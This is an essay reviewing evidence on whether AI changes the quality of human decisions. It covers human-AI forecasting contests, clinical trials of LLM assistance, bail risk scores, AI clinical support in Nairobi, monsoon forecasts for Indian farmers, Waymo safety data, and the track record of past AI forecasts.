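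Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and AI programs answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by an average of 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer lead was far too small to distinguish from chance, but results varied so much from question to question that this doesn't prove the teams were equally good.

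The four best individual forecasters were still people. A team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by 12 points, so anyone who relies on such a program has to choose it carefully. The results also come from whole systems, many of which search for news and combine several models, so they are good evidence about AI forecasting but weak evidence about what predicting unlabelled text achieves by itself.

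### When two heads are worse than one

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating content. MIT Sloan reports that combinations also tended to succeed where people alone outperformed the AI.

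Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, a machine diagnoses 80% correctly, and their errors are independent, then both are right in 56% of cases, only the machine in 24%, only the doctor in 14%, and neither in 6%. A doctor who could always tell which of them was right would reach 94%. One who always followed the machine would get 80%, and one who chose between them by coin toss 75%.

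To do better than the machine alone, the doctor must choose correctly in more than $24/38$, or 63%, of the cases in which exactly one of them is right. If the machine's accuracy rises to 95%, the required share rises to 89%, because the machine is rarely the one that is wrong in those cases. A doctor who is no better at spotting the machine's errors will then find it harder to improve on its results.

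This is a demanding standard for a combination. The doctor who tosses a coin still gets more diagnoses right with the machine than without it. So the meta-analysis doesn't show that AI makes people's decisions worse. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge would care mainly whether the doctor improves. Most of the experiments also used systems older than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

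### Doctors and GPT-4

Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use conventional resources, and some, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped the physicians, even though GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

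*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the uncertainty range for the benefit ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. The trial therefore can't rule out a useful improvement. The paper also describes another trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 10.2 that excludes zero, but took about two minutes longer per case.

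Small trials often leave this kind of doubt. According to the calculation in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), the trial needed 35 physicians per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference. By the same calculation, it would have needed about 360 per group to detect a 5-point difference. A modest benefit can matter when doctors see thousands of patients, but most trials of this size would miss it.

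How a doctor uses an AI may matter as much as which AI it is. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either a first or second opinion on a diagnosis. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, though doctors working with the AI again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone. Pooled results for several measures of diagnosis also favour doctors with language models over doctors without them. But the size of the benefit varies widely, and trials that found no benefit may be less likely to be published.

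Researchers have found similar problems in tasks other than diagnosis from written cases. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) discusses experiments by Alex Moehring and co-authors in which giving fact-checkers and radiologists help from AI produced disappointing results.

### Members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had one of ten medical problems. In one, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The participants had to name possible causes and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or to join a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home,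 and mostly searched the internet.

The researchers first gave the complete descriptions directly to the models. They later checked whether each model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in its conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right action, given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
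| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. At that ratio, if a third of assisted participants had named one, nearly half of the control group would have.

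The table shows that performance fell in two stages. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time when they read the full case, but 69% of the time when they talked to a participant. Participants then often left that condition out of their answers, which accounts for a further loss of about 34 percentage points. Command R+ did worst with the full cases but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. That difference is within the margin of error, but it doesn't support the idea that the model with the best test score will be the most helpful.

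Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find out what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which limited the answer they could get. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

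The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on exam questions about the same medical topics, and the models' scores were largely unrelated to how participants did. Simulated participants, played by a language model, did better than the real ones and only weakly predicted their results.

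### Training compute and professional work

In two experiments, the economist Ali Merali directly tested the original forecast's link between computing power and decisions. Merali randomly assigned professionals to models trained with different amounts of compute, then measured how fast and how well the professionals worked.

In an experiment described in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 translators translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, with one of 13 models or without any. Three professional translators graded each result on a seven-point scale. Access to a model cut the average time from about ten minutes to seven, and models with more training compute helped more. A second paper with the same main title (Merali, 2025) reported on over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included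 judging vendor contracts, testing statistical hypotheses and making presentation slides.

| Effect of ten times more training compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | about 6% less |
| Grade of assisted work | 0.25 points higher | no change |
| Grade of the model's own work | n/a | 0.51 points higher |

The 6% saving could easily be due to chance. If compute had no effect on time, about three in ten such experiments would still give an estimate at least this far from zero. Merali found a more reliable link between task time and a model's release date, which reflects better methods as well as more compute. Each year of progress cut task time by about 8%.

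In the second experiment, professionals did not get the full benefit of the strongest models' skill. On the graded tasks, which required only analysis and writing, professionals without AI scored 3.52 on average, while those with AI scored about 4.35, whichever model they had. The weakest models scored between 3.3 and 3.7 on their own, so people improved on these models' drafts. The strongest scored up to 6 on their own, and professionals who used them would have earned better grades by submitting the models' work unchanged.

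Merali concludes that people can improve work that is only slightly better than their own, but drag much better work down toward their own level. But we can't tell from the grades alone where the quality was lost. A professional who asked for only part of what the task required would have received a worse draft than the model produced from the full instructions, much as Bean's participants did. Doubling people's pay for a grade of 5 or more should have discouraged them from spoiling good drafts.

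Results may differ for translators because they can compare each sentence with the original and recognise a good one, which is harder to do with a recommendation about a contract. This would also explain why weaker translators gained most. With ten times more compute, the slower half saved 21.1% of their time, compared with 4.9% for the faster half.

Weaker performers don't always gain. When Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an AI adviser, strong performers did better and weak performers did worse. Business advice is closer than translation to what the forecast described. An entrepreneur has to decide which suggestions suit a particular shop or farm, and it may take months to find out whether a choice was right. People who are already good at such choices are likely to get more out of the same advice.

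These experiments support the forecast about speed more than the one about the quality of decisions. They measured short tasks done in a chat window, without the tools that current AI agents use. Savings on tasks that required several steps in other software were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though agents built for such work might save more.

### What better models have changed

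Better models have clearly reduced one cause of bad decisions, bad advice. The rising grades for models' own work and the nearly closed gap in the Metaculus contests are good evidence of this. Bean's participants would probably benefit from better models too. Even when given the full case, the three models they used chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, so part of the failure came from gaps in the models' knowledge.

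Incomplete questions are a harder problem to solve. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a person's first, partial description and a case that is ready for diagnosis the preformulation gap. Doctors close it by asking about the patient's history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. When a test supplies the full history, the model has little of this gap left to close.

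A model could close the gap itself by asking good questions, but the models in a September 2026 test often stopped asking too soon. *MedRoundsQA* had models and resident physicians question the same simulated patient, for up to 20 turns, on 60 difficult cases. The residents diagnosed 48% correctly, nearly twice the rate of the models. One model stopped after about five turns and got 25% right. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 alone beat physicians, but the written cases there contained the information that the models in *MedRoundsQA* had to ask for.

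Advice is no use if people reject it, and the flat grades in Merali's second experiment suggest that better models alone don't make people accept it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined how doctors respond to a model's advice. For each of 16 questions, physicians first answered unaided, then saw an answer with cited sources from a model called CORA, and could change their own. Nobody told them whether CORA was right. The physicians became more accurate with its help, though part of the gain could come from a second look at the question.

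People can also trust wrong advice, as the study's title indicates some of these physicians did. Explaining a recommendation may not protect them. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. A model that indicated when it lacked an answer would make this mistake less likely, but the leading models still differ widely in how often they guess.

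As models improve, following them without question does less harm on average, and the case for letting the machine decide alone, rather than combining its judgement with a person's, increasingly strengthens. That would change who makes decisions, which the forecast counts as one kind of transformation. But the scores that seem to justify this change come mostly from written cases, which don't measure what happens to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that a model's help did not significantly reduce treatment failures among 9,691 patients at clinics in Kenya.

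## Systems in use: what happened to decisions

Trials usually last weeks, and participants know they are being watched. Courts, clinics and taxi companies use machines for years, with real consequences, so observing that use can show whether people keep following a machine's advice once it has become routine. Observation alone can't show what the machine caused. If a court adopts a risk score in a year when the police make fewer arrests, fewer people will go to jail even if no judge reads the score. The best studies of deployed systems therefore look for fair comparisons that arose by accident, such as between cases just before and after a policy began overnight, or between nearly identical cases on either side of a cutoff.

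### Bail: the calculated gains

Soon after an arrest in the US, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial, must first pay cash bail, or must stay in jail. In New York City, the law directs judges to base this decision on what will bring the defendant back to court. Bail is therefore a good test of whether better predictions change decisions.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on the city's past cases and calculated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Crime here mostly meant missed court dates.

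The court assigned cases to judges at random, which let the researchers estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Since both get similar cases, researchers can start with the 90 defendants the lenient judges released, whose behaviour they know, and have the algorithm pick ten of them to jail. They can then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the 80 the strict judges released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

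The judges handled high-risk defendants worst. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people, but the additional people came from the whole range of predicted risk instead of from the top. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses.

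Kleinberg's algorithm used supervised learning. The tools that courts use are mostly simpler. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most resemble old-fashioned statistical formulas with a handful of factors, and could identify only one that used more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, considers a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. Courts' experience with such scores therefore shows what institutions do with predictions, but it is not evidence about unsupervised learning.

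### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million cases and found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people. Over time they returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

A large county in Texas introduced its risk score overnight, so researchers could compare cases just before and just after the change. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) reports that pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but that the effect didn't last beyond two months.

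*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines a risk score that Virginia judges used in sentencing. Nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff received a recommendation against prison or jail. According to a 2019 version of the paper, people just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people just above it, so judges paid some attention to the recommendation. But fewer than half of those who received it avoided incarceration. Prison and jail terms shifted from low scorers to high scorers without changing the total, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

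One reason is that the judges had aims the score didn't represent. Age is among the best predictors of crime, so young offenders got high scores. But judges were systematically lenient with them, because courts have long regarded youth as reducing blame. Someone who compares the judges' decisions only with a prediction of reoffending would count this leniency as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how badly judges predict and how much an algorithm could improve on them. The predictions were also weak. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

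Judges do make prediction errors, however. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. It compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a more lenient judge wouldn't look less accurate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

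The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of facts it didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. Requiring judges to always follow the algorithm would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges.

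The newest evidence from New York is *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), which examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool scores each defendant from 0 to 25 for the likelihood of attending every court date. In the table, "release" means release without bail or supervision.

| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judge ordered release | Judge ordered release when the tool recommended it |
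|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

In the latest validation, 90% of the people judges released in line with the tool's recommendation attended every court date. That supports the tool, although the people judges held despite its recommendation might have done worse. The tool recommended release for 87% of Black and 85% of white defendants. In violent felony cases where it recommended release, judges released 26% of Black defendants and 43% of white defendants. Adjusting for charges, criminal history and other differences narrowed the gap from 17 points to 9.

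These figures show how often judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation, but not whether the tool influenced those decisions. Goh, Rempel and Weill point out that some judges may never have looked at the recommendation.

A randomised trial can separate the PSA's influence on judges from simple agreement with them. The first such trial in a working court involved 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but made errors about reoffending at much the same rate as judges who didn't see it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, which covers 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there decided from paper files alone, and a random half of defendants had a PSA report in their file.

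In Utah the score did change decisions. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6% when they had one, a difference far too large to be chance. But the PSA recommended release in about two thirds of cases, and judges who saw that recommendation still imposed cash bail 72% of the time. The rearrest rates that Imai and colleagues give for each combination of advice and decision imply that about 16% of defendants without a score and 17% of those with one were rearrested within two years. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the extra releases did not clearly increase crime.

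Imai and colleagues also object to risk scores in principle. A score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, which isn't enough to decide whether bail would help. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of rearrest if released without bail. Cash bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10%, but the second would pay, go home and still have a 30% risk. Bail could be worthwhile only for the first, even though their scores are the same. This is the difference between seeing and doing in Pearl's hierarchy, and a more accurate score would not remove it.

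Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Better scores might have more influence, but judges could still override them and would still have other aims.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. Before it used language models, it built decision trees into its electronic records to remind staff what to do about some common conditions. Korom and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that these fixed rules couldn't cover the variety of cases a clinician sees in a day. Penda then tried a language model, and redesigned the system to step in at important points without giving so many warnings that staff would ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

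The resulting program, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of likely errors. The clinician can ignore the warning. In a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to physicians who reviewed a sample of the records. Penda had to actively encourage its staff to use the program before it got these results.

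This is better evidence of changed decisions than most bail studies offer, because the clinicians were treating their own patients. But the reviewing physicians saw only what the clinicians wrote, and a program that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it was. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, also took part in the study. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries, which fits the finding on treatment failures from the trial of 9,691 patients in Kenya.

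Of the systems described here, AI Consult depends most on unsupervised learning from text. The decision trees failed because somebody had to write a rule for every situation. A language model can comment on cases that nobody at Penda anticipated, largely because of its pretraining, though AI Consult's model had also gone through later training.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

An Indian farmer who depends on rain has to decide when to sow. If two dry weeks follow the first showers, seedlings already sown may die, and the farmer has to buy seed again. Waiting too long shortens the growing season. A forecast of when sustained rains will begin could therefore be very valuable if it arrives before the farmer buys seed.

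In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that the messages arrived up to four weeks before the rain. The forecasters combined learned weather models with a statistical model of when the monsoon had arrived in the past. According to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), they chose the weather models by testing how well each predicted a date that mattered to farmers, in years outside its training data. The 2025 monsoon stopped advancing for several weeks, which is unusual, and the forecasts predicted the pause.

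Unsupervised learning contributed a lot here through the weather models. But these models also depend on physics-based programs, and people designed the forecast around the sowing decision.

It is less clear how many farmers acted on the messages. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* credits the programme with helping them decide when to plant, whether to buy more seed and whether to switch crops. To measure this, researchers would have to compare farmers who got the messages with similar farmers who didn't, because farmers without a forecast also wait to plant when they see no rain. Earlier research makes an effect plausible. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that in one study, farmers who learned the season would be shorter than they expected cultivated less land. It also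 describes a 2024 pilot in which 8.6 million farmers received forecasts of the season's total rainfall. If one in twenty of the 38 million farmers changed a sowing date in 2025, that would be 1.9 million decisions, but researchers can't work out the actual share from a count of messages.

### Driverless cars

Judges, clinicians and farmers can all ignore a machine, but Waymo's cars have no driver to overrule the software that decides when to brake, turn and give way. In that sense, Waymo has changed decisions more completely than any of the other systems.

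Waymo reports on more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were involved in 841 fewer crashes with injuries (82%) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, Waymo reports 55 fewer (95%), which implies about three instead of 58. With so few crashes, chance matters more, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the figure for human drivers is exactly right.

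Waymo made this comparison itself, but an independent one had a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies report even slight bumps that human drivers would never report, so IIHS had to decide which crashes to count. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers judged only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars serious enough that a driver would probably have had to tell the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than people did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, the fourth city, they crashed more often than people.

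The evidence is strong for city streets that Waymo has mapped in advance, but much weaker for other roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out the limit to mapped streets. Waymo has described its human benchmarks as crash rates for surface streets, which excludes freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still providing more than 500,000 weekly rides on city streets.

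A closed freeway is an unusual situation on a familiar road, but a human driver would usually understand what a line of patrol cars means. So a system can make better decisions than people on average and still fail in rare cases that people find easy, much as Kelly and colleagues found with their simple questions. Crash figures don't show how much of Waymo's success comes from unsupervised learning, because the system also relies on labelled sensor data, simulation and detailed maps.

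### What scientists and executives report

Surveys cover far more uses of AI than these cases do, but they rely on people's own estimates. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. For example, if a laboratory can test two ideas a week and AI raises the number it produces from two to six, four untested ideas join the queue every week. The laboratory may still benefit if it gets better at choosing which two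 to test. TasteVal suggests that AI could help with that choice, at least where experiments are quick to score.

Business leaders report smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Much of the period they looked back on came before reasoning models and capable agents, so the answers may already be out of date. Executives may also not notice when a few employees make better decisions, because many other things affect a firm's productivity.

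### Does human and organisational change set the pace?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation for this pattern in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens more than progress in AI itself will. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

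Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If AI cut discovery to a single day, the whole process would still take seven years, only about 30% less than before. They want to know whether testing could become faster, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones, which would leave people with much of the work that is hardest to speed up.

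They contrast their position with the belief that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of the earlier essay, argues that the comparison with ordinary technologies understates how different superintelligent AI may be.

A narrower reply, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, is that much of the delay comes from people having to accept a machine's advice in every case, and a system that acts alone doesn't need them to. In Utah, judges could reject the PSA's recommendation for each defendant, and usually did when it recommended release. Once Waymo has permission to operate in a city, nobody has to approve each turn its cars make, and a software improvement can affect every later ride.

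This reply seems right about decisions that an institution has already handed over to machines, but the institution must first decide to hand them over. Waymo needed maps and permission before it could carry passengers, and California withdrew part of that permission after a few incidents without injuries. A court would need a change in the law before it could let an algorithm set bail, and people would then argue about whose aims the algorithm should pursue, including how lenient it should be with young defendants. Where no regulator or professional stands in the way, as in much of software and online advertising, systems that act alone could spread much faster than bail algorithms have.

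## Past forecasts and surveys of experts

Forecasters have predicted for years what machines will be able to do and how that will change work and decisions. Many of the dates they gave have passed, so we can check how accurate those forecasts were and judge how much weight to give current ones.

### Trend lines, mechanisms and polls

Most forecasters of AI extend a trend, reason from the causes of progress or ask experts what they expect, and these methods fail in different ways.

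Anyone who extends a trend has to choose a measure, a starting date and the shape of the curve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes how these choices misled him. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend lasted. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecast of only two more points will be far too low. A trend can also break without warning, as the trend in OpenAI's loss did in early 2026.

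Even a steady trend may not show when something important will happen. METR's time horizon measures the length, in hours of human expert work, of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used it to predict when an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does.

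Forecasters who predict progress by listing its causes can miss one. In July 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt listed possible improvements to predict how well models would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. He could easily imagine a gain of 14 percentage points, but the actual gain was 18. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) concluded that he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that new models would train on more data as well as being larger.

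Survey results depend heavily on the wording of the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, although a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. The 2047 date also depends on some judgement by the analysts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and there are several reasonable ways to do both.

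Researchers can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected one of its results, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It had asked panelists to predict what the panel would say, but reported their answers as the probability of the outcome. The two can be very different. If everyone expects 30% of a panel to call progress rapid, the chance that most of the panel will do so is close to zero.

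### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021, Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four tests. The forecasters came from the platform Hypermind and competed for prizes.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising pictures altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

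The largest error was on MATH, where the best score at the time of the forecast was 6.9%. The forecasters expected the odds of a right answer to double in a year, but the odds rose nearly fourteenfold. The best score was already close to the 52% they had predicted for 2025. Nearly all of the gain came from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text. Google announced Minerva on the day the question closed. If it had done so a day later, the same forecast would have looked too high, so the size of a single error can depend a lot on timing.

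Forecasts improved the next year. Steinhardt made his own, and the results for both MATH and MMLU fell well within the range he had considered likely. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. He ranked AI experts below them, general superforecasters lower still and the Hypermind forecasters last. He had earlier thought experts were the most pessimistic, but he had based that impression on casual conversations, and people may think more carefully when they write down a probability.

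The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compares their forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
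|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less in 2024 than it did, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed. On the 38 questions settled so far, individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which favours the rule.

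The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Eleven months later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted this kind of progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

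AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, have risen faster than forecast. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 scored 24% at the end of 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

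Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecasts were mostly right for tests related to AI research. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected human-level AI by 2040, so they were probably more optimistic than AI researchers as a whole.

Sceptics have also claimed that models could never learn a particular ability from text alone. In their 2020 paper about the octopus, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got wrong answers. They argued that this problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. Their prediction about arithmetic was wrong. The largest version of GPT-3, a base model trained on text and released the same year, added two-digit numbers almost without error. Bender and Koller could reply that a correct sum doesn't show that a model knows what numbers refer to, which was their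 main concern.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train radiologists and compete to hire them. The website AI Forecast Ledger counts his forecast as a miss in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

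Hinton predicted the end of an occupation based only on programs' ability to read scans. Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading scans and half on other work, such as advising doctors and carrying out procedures. A program that halves the reading time lets them do the same work in 75% of the time. If hospitals then give them a third more of both kinds of work, the hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Radiologists must also use a program's advice well, and the disappointing results of Moehring's experiments suggest that this is difficult.

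The website also counts three predictions about 2025 as misses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human. Of the five predictions settled by September 2026, only one, about the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. But this grading treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd thinks AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

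In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The forecast's detail makes it easier to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. They later raised their estimate to about 75%.

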